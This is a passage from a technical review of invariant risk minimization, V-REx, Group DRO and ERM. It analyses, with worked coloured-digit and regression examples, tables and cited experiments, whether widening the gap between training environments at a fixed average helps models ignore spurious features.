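In the coloured digits, the loss of any fixed model is a linear function of the flip probability, so giving one environment a weight of $1+k$ and the other $-k$ is equivalent to training on an imaginary environment that lies beyond the first by $k$ times the gap. With the original flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, setting $k = 3$ and giving the larger weight to the 0.2 environment produces a flip probability of 0.5, at which colour doesn't predict the label. Group DRO has $k = 0$, so it doesn't extrapolate beyond 0.2.

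Krueger and colleagues tested these methods on the original digits with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. V-REx reached 68.7% in the reversed environment and MM-REx 66.1%, close to IRM's 66.9%. Group DRO reached 22.3% and ERM 17.1%. Group DRO's low score is expected from the flip probabilities, because colour still predicts the label better than shape in its worst environment, the one at 0.2. The high scores warrant more caution, because Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some results depended on tuning with the test set. When they chose settings without test data in the DomainBed benchmark suite, V-REx scored 52.1% on the suite's version of the task and ERM scored 52.0%.

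Comparing losses can also mislead. In the two-environment regression, the invariant predictor has errors of 10 and 20, because the target is noisier in the second environment. The pooled predictor has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Its total error and the variance of its errors are both lower, so it has a lower V-REx objective at any $\beta$. Group DRO fits the noisier environment and gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.95, slightly more than ERM does. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in larger versions of this regression and state that IRM has the advantage when label noise differs between environments. V-REx did better than IRM when they varied the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training environments.

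### How each penalty grows with the gap

Moving two equal-sized environments apart around a fixed average flip probability of 0.2 isolates the effect of the gap. Suppose one simple rule uses only colour and another uses only shape, each with the confidence that suits the pooled data. The colour rule has a pooled cross-entropy of 0.500 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the shape rule has 0.562. The colour rule's ERM loss is therefore 0.062 nats lower at every gap.

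When the colour rule is right it assigns the true label a probability of 0.8, and when it is wrong, 0.2. Its loss in an environment with flip probability $p$ is

$$R(p) = (1-p)\log\tfrac{5}{4} + p\log 5$$

This rises by $\log 4$ for each unit of $p$. The losses in the two environments therefore differ by $\log 4$ times the gap, and their variance is

$$\frac{(\log 4)^2 \times \text{gap}^2}{4}$$

For IRMv1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale $w$ is $\log 4 \times (p - 0.2)$. The rule is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, each by half the gap. In each environment, the squared derivative equals the V-REx variance. The shape rule has no penalty under either method, because its error rate is 25% in both environments and its confidence matches that rate.

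Dividing colour's advantage of 0.062 by the penalty gives the weight at which the objective starts to prefer shape. This holds for IRMv1 as written and for V-REx with averaged losses. The V-REx formula above sums the two losses, so its $\beta$ must be twice as large.

| Gap | Flip probabilities | Penalty on the colour rule | Penalty weight needed to prefer shape | Colour's weight under Group DRO (shape: 1.10) | $k$ at which MM-REx drops colour |
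|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | none is enough | 1.39 | none is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.0048 | 13 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.019 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.00, 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Group DRO responds to the gap for a different reason. The colour rule's error in the worse environment is 20% plus half the gap, so it exceeds the shape rule's 25% once the gap is above 0.1. The table shows the log-odds weight that Group DRO gives colour when it can combine both cues. This weight would be best in the worse environment alone, so it falls as the gap grows. ERM gives colour a weight of 1.39 in every row.

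The calculation for the two penalties compares rules that use only colour or only shape, but a real model can combine the two or make less confident predictions. Both make colour harder to remove. The best pooled combination of colour and shape has a loss of 0.415, so giving up colour raises the loss by 0.147 instead of 0.062. The combination's losses also vary less between environments than those of colour alone. For the shape rule to have a lower penalised loss than this combination under V-REx, the penalty weight must reach about 51 at a gap of 0.1, 13 at 0.2 and 3.2 at 0.4. For IRMv1, the weights are about 78, 19 and 4.8.

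Shrinking is mainly a problem for V-REx. A colour rule with half the log-odds has a quarter of the variance, and its pooled loss of 0.544 is still below that of shape. IRMv1 penalises such a rule for being underconfident, and at a gap of 0.1 the rule's average penalty roughly doubles. V-REx also never removes colour entirely at a finite $\beta$, because when colour's weight is already small, reducing it further lowers accuracy in proportion to the weight but lowers the variance only in proportion to the square of the weight.

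The V-REx objective still depends on the square of the gap. Every model's loss is linear in the flip probability, so with the average fixed, the gap has no effect on the pooled loss and enters the objective only through $\beta \times \text{gap}^2$. Doubling the gap is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by four. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a larger penalty weight could therefore achieve the same result as a wider gap. Any advantage of a wider gap must come from avoiding the practical difficulties of large weights, such as the noise in losses estimated from few examples. Experiments that vary the gap at a fixed average can test how closely trained networks follow this arithmetic.

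### When the spurious feature is already known

The best-known form of group DRO does not use the gap between environments. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the researcher knows the spurious feature and can divide the training data by it. Its Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, and each of the four combinations of bird and background is a group. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies every image in two of the groups, however the data were collected. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

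Group DRO requires group labels during training but not at test time. It also requires strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the training data. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3% for ERM. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Under standard settings, both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a network able to fit every training example has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the largest loss has the same effect as minimising the average. The same reasoning applies to V-REx and IRMv1, because a loss close to zero in every environment leaves hardly any variance or gradient to penalise, whatever the gap.

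### Later versions of the idea

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) make the comparison explicit by giving each environment its own classifier. The model's prediction is the average of these classifiers, and each is trained in turn to make the average as good as possible in its own environment. Training reaches an equilibrium when no change to a single classifier would improve the average in that classifier's environment. If each classifier is flexible enough to move the average anywhere, an equilibrium average must be optimal in every environment, which is the IRM condition. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibrium solutions are the same as the IRM solutions, including for nonlinear classifiers. With flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and a representation that includes colour, there is no equilibrium, because the best weight for colour is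 2.20 in one environment and 0.85 in the other, and each update undoes the last.

A more recent statistical version models the variation directly. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) give every candidate feature two competing explanations. Either it helps to determine the target, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or it is a consequence of the target, with a separate coefficient in each:

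$$y^e = \sum_{j\in I}\beta_j x_j^e + \varepsilon^e \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_j^e = \mu_j^e + \alpha_j^e\, y^e + \xi_j^e$$

Here $I$ is the set of invariant features. The method computes the probability of each explanation given the data. Differences between environments provide evidence because a single shared coefficient cannot fit a relation that changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the strength of the effects, the probability of the correct set approaches 1 as the data grow. They also prove that a comparable analysis of the pooled data tends to include the spurious features, unless their effects cancel when averaged over environments.

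Their first simulation compares the benefit of adding a different environment with the benefit of adding more data. They started with one environment, added a second with identical spurious effects, and then added a third in which every spurious effect had the opposite sign. The third improved recovery of the correct features far more than the second. Three environments with 25 observations each did better than two identical ones with 50 each, despite having fewer observations in total. When there was only one invariant feature, identical environments gave poor results at every sample size. The reversed environment also weakens the average spurious effect, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. But the pooled analysis improved little with the same weakened average.

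A second simulation comes closer to isolating the effect of the gap. With three or more environments, Zhang and colleagues moved the spurious coefficients away from their starting values in directions that sum to zero, so the average coefficient stayed the same as the differences grew. Larger differences improved recovery for their own method and for the other methods that compare environments, including invariant causal prediction. Pooled methods improved only slightly, even with 200 observations per environment instead of 50. This supports the view that the gap is a signal in its own right, at least for linear data with ten features that the researcher has already measured. A network trained on images, by contrast, has to construct its features while being penalised for using the wrong ones.

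## The view that a wide gap does not guarantee an invariant model

Sceptics regard the coloured digits as an unusually easy case, because they have a single spurious feature and two environments are enough to expose it. A model can keep using spurious features when there are too few environments for the number of features, when the penalty does not detect the model's dependence on them, when a large network memorises the exceptions, or when the environments are too alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an overlapping list and adds that a representation can collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative. A wider gap between environments would fix only some of these failures.

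### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification problem with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The model's only input is a mixture of the two, $x = f(z_c, z_e)$. Data from each environment are unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling.

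If $f$ is linear and the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$, then, barring coincidences in the means and variances, every useful linear representation that meets the IRM condition ignores the spurious features. If $E$ is instead $d_e$ or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, meets the condition, and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

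An example with two spurious features and two environments is enough to show why. Suppose both features have variance 1 and their means for the label $+1$ are as follows, with the signs reversed for $-1$.

| Environments | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap, environment 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Narrow gap, environment 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Wide gap, environment 1 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
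| Wide gap, environment 2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Each feature is unstable, but their sum has the same mean and variance in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint. In the wide pair, each feature's relation to the label reverses between environments, but the sum is unaffected. If both means are negative in a test environment, the classifier predicts the wrong label.

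A wider gap therefore doesn't fix this failure, but a third environment whose means do not add up to 1.2 would show that the sum is not stable. One exception is a second environment that exactly reverses both features' correlations with the label, because then no informative combination of them is stable. But with equal amounts of data from each environment, the correlations would cancel in the pooled data, so a linear classifier trained by ERM would also ignore both features.

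Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% if their correlations stayed the same as in training. They trained IRM five times and evaluated it on new environments, with and without reversing the spurious means. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed badly under reversal. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

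*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM as "doubly underspecified", because in practice the training data cover only some of the environments and include only finitely many examples from each. Rosenfeld and colleagues' model assumes unlimited examples from each environment, and having too few environments is still enough to make IRM fail. An image may contain hundreds of spurious features, but few datasets have hundreds of environments.

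*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021), which two of the critics co-wrote, offers a partial answer. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses one group per round. Each round keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments, given the label, match across the group's environments. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, while ERM and IRM can still fail in the same model when there are no more environments than spurious features. But the proof assumes that the spurious features' variances and correlations with each other differ randomly between environments. In the two-feature example these do not differ, so the method would keep the misleading sum.

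Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if $f$ is nonlinear, even a large number of training environments does not guarantee an invariant model. They draw a ball around the spurious means of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. They then construct a representation that contains only the invariant features inside the balls, but both invariant and spurious features outside them. With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, fewer than four training inputs in a million fall outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In an environment far from all the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the balls, where the model predicts exactly as ERM would. If the spurious correlations are strongly reversed in that environment, the model is wrong on almost every input.

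This construction still works when two training environments are moved further apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to cover the space of possible environments, and that ERM should then do as well as IRM. Their theorem shows that the objective has nearly the same value for this predictor as for the invariant one, but not that gradient descent would find this predictor.

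Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that one can tell from an input which environment it came from. The coloured-digit environments overlap completely, because both contain red and green versions of every digit and differ only in the proportions. Environments can therefore differ widely in how well a feature predicts the label without their inputs being widely separated, and only the first kind of difference helps a method that compares environments.

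### A penalty that accepts the wrong model

The second failure does not require many spurious features. In their two-bit version of the coloured digits, Kamath and colleagues lower the error rate of shape to 0.1 and set the flip probabilities of colour to 0.2 and 0.25, so shape is the better cue in both environments. They use labels of $+1$ and $-1$, minimise half the squared error, and compare ERM, exact IRM, and IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight. In the predictions below, a positive value favours the label that shape indicates.

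| Method | Prediction, cues agree | Prediction, cues disagree | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, but IRMv1 relies on it more than ERM does and has a higher loss when colour's correlation with the label reverses. (Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM at 0.9, but ERM's predictions give 0.30.)

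The algebra shows why. Let $a$ be the prediction when the cues agree and $b$ the prediction when they disagree. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment with flip probability $p$ when

$$\big[0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 - 0.9a + 0.1b\big] + p\,\big[0.8(b^2 - a^2) + a - b\big] = 0$$

This equation holds at two values of $p$ only if both brackets are zero, in which case it holds at every value. The second bracket is zero if $a = b$ or if $a + b = 1.25$. The first case gives the shape rule, with both predictions at 0.8, and the rule that always predicts zero. The second case gives the predictor in the table, with $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, and the predictor with those two values swapped. Adding infinitely many environments would not remove these extra solutions, because each new equation is a combination of the first two.

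IRMv1 accepts these solutions because it checks only whether multiplying all of a model's predictions by the same number would help. At a flip probability of 0.2, the best predictions would be 0.946 when the cues agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The IRMv1 solution is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, and the two errors cancel. Exact IRM rejects the solution because it allows any change to the classifier, including correcting the two predictions separately.

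The four solutions do not depend on the width of the gap. IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss, which depends only on the average flip probability. Kamath and colleagues find that it selects the shape rule if the average lies between 0.29 and 0.71. IRMv1 therefore fails with environments at 0.05 and 0.45, which have a gap of 0.4 and an average of 0.25, but succeeds with environments at 0.2 and 0.4, which have half that gap and an average of 0.3. At a finite penalty weight, widening the gap while keeping the average at 0.225 even moves the model away from the ERM solution and towards the worse one, because it increases the penalty for violating the second bracket.

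This failure does not change accuracy in the two-bit problem, because all three predictors follow shape whenever the cues disagree and differ only in confidence. That difference could affect accuracy on real images, where a predictor may rely on colour if a digit is badly drawn. With squared loss, the extra solutions also disappear once the error rate of shape exceeds about 14.6%, which explains why IRMv1 finds the shape rule in the original problem, where that rate is 25%. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure at a shape error rate of 5%.

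Networks trained with IRMv1 on images with the failing parameters did about as badly as those trained with ERM. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately. On the original digits, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM.

A defender can also answer that the failure comes from this penalty. V-REx instead compares losses, and in the failing example the losses at two flip probabilities are equal only if $a = b$ or $a + b = 2.5$. The best predictor that satisfies either condition is the shape rule, so V-REx with a large enough weight ignores colour, and a wider gap reduces the weight needed.

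Kamath and colleagues construct a case where two features are each invariant and exact IRM must select one. The first has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between environments. If $\theta_e$ is negative in training, IRM selects the second feature, which is worse wherever $\theta_e$ is positive. Here too, the selection depends on the average over the training environments, not the distance between them. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, found that IRMv1 was sensitive to the scale of the true weights in a regression. IRMv1 beat ERM in all their settings when they drew the weights from a Gaussian with a scale of 0.35, but lost in all of them at a scale of 0.1.

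### Memorised exceptions

Both earlier views rely on the assumption that using colour where it is unreliable raises a model's training loss. A large network can keep this loss low by following colour on most images and memorising the rest, which also brings the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties close to zero.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate this effect in a small classification problem. Each input has a core feature that always indicates the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and a set of random numbers unique to the example. They multiply the spurious feature by five so that the model learns it faster. Without the random numbers, ERM learns the spurious feature first, then has to learn the core feature to fit the remaining 10%, and generalises well. When the random numbers are included, ERM uses them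 to memorise the 10% instead, so it fits the training data perfectly but fails on new examples where the spurious feature is wrong.

Their theorem extends this result to any spurious feature that agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples, provided that it is much easier to learn than the random features. In the limit of large datasets and weak regularisation, a linear model's predictions on new data follow the spurious feature. If so, ERM would still rely on that feature even if the environments differed so much that the pooled correlation almost vanished. However, one stated condition is too weak, because it requires only that the random features greatly outnumber the logarithm of the number of examples. A million examples and 1,000 random features easily meet this condition, but a linear model cannot memorise 100,000 exceptions with so few features. The result needs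 a model that can memorise all the exceptions, which make up almost half of the data when agreement is near 50.1%.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, treat memorisation as a cost that depends on the number of exceptions. Suppose that the invariant features predict the labels perfectly before someone flips a fraction $\eta$ of them at random, and that the spurious feature agrees with the original labels at a rate $\rho$. A model that uses invariant features has to memorise the flipped labels, which are a fraction $\eta$ of the data. One that uses the spurious feature has to memorise a larger fraction, and the difference is

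$$(1-\rho)(1-2\eta)$$

Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove that this solution relies on the spurious feature if that feature's simplicity saves more weight than memorising the additional exceptions adds. With 10,000 examples and no label noise, lowering $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the number of additional exceptions from 1,000 to 4,000. More diverse data can therefore still help a network that memorises, but by lowering the average strength of the correlation rather than by widening the gap, which does not appear in the formula.

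Methods that compare environments can also fail when they fit all the training data. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study two environments that share a core signal and a spurious signal. The spurious signal has strength 1 in the first environment and $\theta_2$ in the second, with $\theta_2$ between $-1$ and 1 inclusive. They prove that in some high-dimensional settings, every learning rule that fits all the training data with a positive margin will, with high probability, have an error of at least one half at some strength of the spurious signal. This includes rules that use the environment labels. An invariant classifier that fits the data exists, but no method can reliably find it.

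A wide gap is not enough to avoid this result. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the result holds for every $\theta_2$ from 1 down to slightly below zero, including the case where the spurious signal is absent from the second environment ($\theta_2 = 0$). It extends to a complete reversal, the widest possible gap, only if the first environment has more than 4,600 times as much data as the second. In simulations by Wald and colleagues with $\theta_2 = 0$, IRMv1, V-REx and Group DRO were more robust than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions, but they lost this advantage as the dimension grew and the models began to fit every training example.

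Their remedy makes the gap useful again by testing for invariance on data the model has not fitted. They train a separate classifier on half of each environment's data, then use the other half to choose only two numbers, the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ for combining the classifiers. The weights must make the average score for positive examples equal in both environments. With enough data, this forces $v_1 + v_2\theta_2$ towards zero, which removes the spurious signal and leaves a core signal proportional to $v_1 + v_2$. If $\theta_2 = 0.9$, the weights are $-0.9$ and 1, so only a tenth of the core signal remains, along with the noise from both classifiers. If $\theta_2 = 0.5$, half remains. The simplified version of their guarantee requires a gap of more than 0.1.

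Some training penalties may also prevent memorisation. Qiao and Low show that a strong IRMv1 penalty reverses the direction of training on an example once the model becomes too confident about it. In a long training run on coloured digits with 25% label noise, IRM and V-REx largely avoided memorising the noisy labels, while ERM and Group DRO did not. A model that had memorised every training label would still have met the IRM and V-REx objectives, so this protection comes from how training proceeds, not from the objectives themselves. On real datasets, Qiao and Low found no clear advantage over ERM.

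Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training, which trains without environment labels. They first train two networks on different halves of the data, encouraging each to rely on the easy features, and record each network's predictions for the other half. Neither network can have memorised the images in the half it was not trained on, so these held-out predictions reveal the exceptions, the images whose easy features suggest the wrong label. The method then calibrates the held-out probabilities and adds their logarithm to the outputs of a new network during training. This makes the loss low when the background predicts the right label, so the new network learns mostly from images where the background is misleading and has to use other features to classify them.

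This method raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from 72.6% under ERM to 88.1%, and in the worst CelebA group from 47.2% to 90.5%, using group labels only to choose among trained models. Group DRO, which also used group labels in training, reached 86.5% and 88.3%. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the prediction for each training image depended on having trained on that image. Under ERM, this dependence was greater for the rare combinations of bird and background, and the method reduced the difference. The method also gives more weight to rare examples, so the higher accuracy does not by itself prove that memorisation caused the original failure.

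### Similar environments and low training loss

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, connect low training loss with the weakness of the IRMv1 penalty. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that its gradient with respect to the scale $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. If the summed loss over the training environments is at most $\delta$, their theorem states that in every environment

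$$\big|\nabla_w R^e\big|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

The proof uses the fact that a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ can be lowered by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so a small loss must have a small gradient. A spurious representation with a low enough loss in every training environment therefore passes the IRMv1 test, even if its penalty would be large in a new environment.

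The bound has no term for the gap between environments, although Yoshida and Slavakis present the problem as one that arises when environments are similar. Similarity matters because it lets a spurious feature produce a low loss in every environment. A wider gap prevents this if the feature is unreliable enough in at least one environment and the network cannot memorise the examples where it fails. If the network can memorise them, the loss falls anyway and the bound applies however wide the gap is.

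The theorem is also of little use for models whose loss is well above zero. For the colour rule in the coloured digits with flip probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25, the bound is about 0.96, but the actual penalty is only 0.0048 because the gap is narrow, an effect the theorem does not capture.

Their regression experiment varied the similarity of the two environments directly. The target was a sum of five causes plus noise, and the model also received five noisy copies of the target. The noise in the copies had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. The error measure below is the average squared weight on the copies, which should be zero.

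| Noise in the two environments | IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.464 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.686 | 0.564 |

The error rises as the environments become more alike, although the results in the first row varied widely between runs. Some of this increase may come from the copies becoming better predictors overall, because their mean noise variance also falls, from 2.02 in the first row to 0.20 in the last.

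The last column shows one version of Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy, which extrapolates the penalty as MM-REx extrapolates the loss. The IRMv1 penalty averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, so the penalty for a mixture of environments is not the weighted average of their separate penalties. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square the gradient for each example before averaging. The new penalty is never smaller than the old one, and it can be combined across environments with negative weights. Their mm-IRMv1 uses the worst such combination, while v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the penalties between environments.

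A drawback of the change is that, when labels are noisy, the new penalty is positive even for an invariant model. In the coloured digits it is about 0.23 for the shape rule and, averaged over the two environments, 0.31 for the colour rule. A sharper distinction is that the shape rule's penalty is the same in both environments and the colour rule's is not, so the method still depends on a difference between the environments. In the regression, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error by 56% in the second row but by only 18% in the last, where the environments were most alike.

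On coloured digits, v-IRMv1 raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, while ERM scored 30.9%. During the last 50 passes through the data, the original IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of both new versions, so a small training penalty was a poor sign of invariance. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, v-IRMv1 scored 75.9%, IRMv1 75.5% and ERM 76.7%.

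## Whether the gap helps when the average strength of the spurious feature is held fixed

When Zheng and Teng widened the gap between their training environments, they also made colour a weaker cue on the pooled data. Either change could explain why ERM did better. Separating the two effects requires widening the gap while holding colour's average strength fixed. Algebra is enough to predict the result for ERM, but methods that compare environments require experiments, which two groups have run.

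### Pooled training depends on the average

Take an image with shape $s$, colour $c$ and label $y$. In environment $e$, colour disagrees with the label with probability $p_e$, whatever the shape, so

$$P_e(s,c,y) = P(s,y)\,\big[(1-p_e)\,\mathbf 1\{c=y\} + p_e\,\mathbf 1\{c\neq y\}\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The factor $P(s,y)$ is the same in every environment, because only the colouring differs. The flip probability appears only to the first power, so averaging over $m$ environments of equal size simply replaces $p_e$ with the mean $\bar p$:

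$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e P_e(s,c,y) = P(s,y)\,\big[(1-\bar p)\,\mathbf 1\{c=y\} + \bar p\,\mathbf 1\{c\neq y\}\big]$$

The pooled loss of a model is its average loss over this distribution, so it depends on the flip probabilities only through $\bar p$. The expected counts for 10,000 training images show this for three pairs of flip probabilities, each with a mean of 0.2. Each cell gives the number of images from the first environment plus the number from the second.

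| Cue that matches the label | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.4 | Pooled, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 + 3,000 | 3,375 + 2,625 | 3,750 + 2,250 | 6,000 |
| Colour only | 1,000 + 1,000 | 1,125 + 875 | 1,250 + 750 | 2,000 |
| Shape only | 750 + 750 | 375 + 1,125 | 0 + 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Neither | 250 + 250 | 125 + 375 | 0 + 500 | 500 |

The pairs differ only in how the images with misleading colours are divided between the two environments, and ERM does not use that information. As the gap widens, a classifier that follows colour does worse in the second environment but better in the first by the same amount. If its confidence is calibrated to the pooled data, its cross-entropy is 0.50 in both environments at a gap of zero. At a gap of 0.4, it is 0.22 in the first and 0.78 in the second, and the average is still 0.50.

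The result holds throughout training as well as for the best possible predictor. Two pairs of environments with the same mean give every model the same expected loss, and therefore the same expected gradient at each step. This also applies to a network that memorises exceptions, since the exceptions are the same. Chen and colleagues' theorem about which feature ERM learns faster is a special case, and they note that it extends to any number of environments.

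Finite samples make almost no difference. With 50,000 training images and a mean of 0.2, about 10,000 have a misleading colour. The standard deviation of that number is 89 if both environments have a flip probability of 0.2, and 77 if one has 0 and the other 0.4.

The argument holds only if the mean is weighted by environment size when sizes differ, and if only the colouring changes between environments. If shape were also less reliable in some environments, the pooled data would depend on whether colour was unreliable in the same ones.

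### The same result for least squares

Zheng and Teng's regression with a noisy copy of the target has the same property. The target is $y = \gamma z_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and the copy is $z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2$. Let $z_1$ have variance $a_e$ in environment $e$, let the noise in the copy have variance $c_e$, and let the noise in the target have variance $b$ everywhere. Least squares uses the data only through averages of squares and products. With bars for means over equal-sized environments, these are

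$$\mathbb E[z_1^2] = \bar a, \qquad \mathbb E[z_1z_2] = \mathbb E[z_1y] = \gamma\bar a$$

$$\mathbb E[z_2^2] = \gamma^2\bar a + b + \bar c, \qquad \mathbb E[z_2y] = \gamma^2\bar a + b$$

The two equations that define the least-squares weights are then

$$\bar a\,w_1 + \gamma\bar a\,w_2 = \gamma\bar a, \qquad \gamma\bar a\,w_1 + (\gamma^2\bar a + b + \bar c)\,w_2 = \gamma^2\bar a + b$$

The first gives $w_1 = \gamma(1-w_2)$. Substituting this into the second cancels every term in $\bar a$ and leaves the ratio of averages given earlier:

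$$w_2 = \frac{b}{b+\bar c}, \qquad w_1 = \gamma\,\frac{\bar c}{b+\bar c}$$

With $b=1$, the copy gets a weight of 0.17 when the two environments have noise variances of 1 and 9, and exactly the same weight when both have a noise variance of 5.

Zheng and Teng instead average the weights that each environment would produce alone. This gives $(0.5+0.1)/2 = 0.30$ for variances of 1 and 9, and 0.17 for variances of 5 and 5. So if their formula were right, a wider gap at a fixed average would make ERM rely more on the copy. This is because $b/(b+c)$ drops steeply when $c$ is small and then levels off, so spreading the values of $c$ around their mean raises its average. Their formula favours wider gaps only because, in their argument, the average noise grows with the gap.

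In this regression, the average to hold fixed is the mean noise variance, not the mean standard deviation. If an experimenter changes the two environments' noise standard deviations from 2 and 2 to 1 and 3, the mean variance rises from 4 to 5, and ERM's weight on the copy falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The gap would seem to have helped ERM slightly, but the weight fell because the copy became noisier on average. The regression experiment of Yoshida and Slavakis could be corrected by holding the mean variance fixed. Their environments with noise standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 have the same mean variance as two environments at 0.72, so comparing those two cases would show how much of IRMv1's error comes from similarity alone.

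### Coloured digits around a fixed average

Choe and colleagues ran the fixed-average experiment on coloured digits. They set the colour-flip probabilities to 0.2 plus and minus half the gap, kept the label noise at 25%, and tested on 10,000 images with a flip probability of 0.9. Colour was right on 80% of the pooled training images at every gap, so it was always a better cue than digit shape in training. They trained a three-layer network with about 167,000 parameters for 500 steps, using all 50,000 training images at each step, and averaged the results over ten runs.

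IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the gap was above zero. Its accuracy passed 50%, the level of random guessing, at a gap of 0.05. It kept rising as the gap widened and came close to the 70.6% of the same network trained on images without colour. Colour's average strength cannot explain this rise, because the pooled data had the same distribution throughout and only the division of the misleading images between the environments changed.

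Choe and colleagues predict ERM's performance from the average strength of the spurious feature. In a related experiment with up to ten environments, they infer that ERM must score below 50% because the mean flip probability is always below 0.25, the error rate of predicting from shape. With flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, ERM scored 28.5% and IRMv1 scored 70.1%.

The trained networks needed a wider gap than the IRMv1 penalty calculation predicts. The calculated penalty weight needed to remove colour is about 78 at a gap of 0.1 and is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Choe and colleagues used a weight of 10,000 after the first 100 steps, which should be enough from a gap of about 0.01. Their networks needed a gap of 0.05 just to pass 50%, and kept improving well beyond that. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, because 25,000 images determine an environment's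 flip probability to within about 0.0025. A more likely cause is the short training run, whose first 100 steps used a penalty weight of only 1. If so, a wide gap helps partly by making the invariant solution easier to reach, even where a narrow gap already makes it the better solution.

Other experiments in the same study changed the average or the label noise. Together they allow a rough comparison of the two influences, although Choe and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. The first row comes from their experiment on the number of classes, which, as described, keeps the original flip probabilities.

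| Flip probabilities | Label noise | Gap | Mean | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 19.6% | 67.6% | 48.0 points |
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 28.5% | 70.1% | 41.6 points |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 61.6% | 71.6% | 10.0 points |
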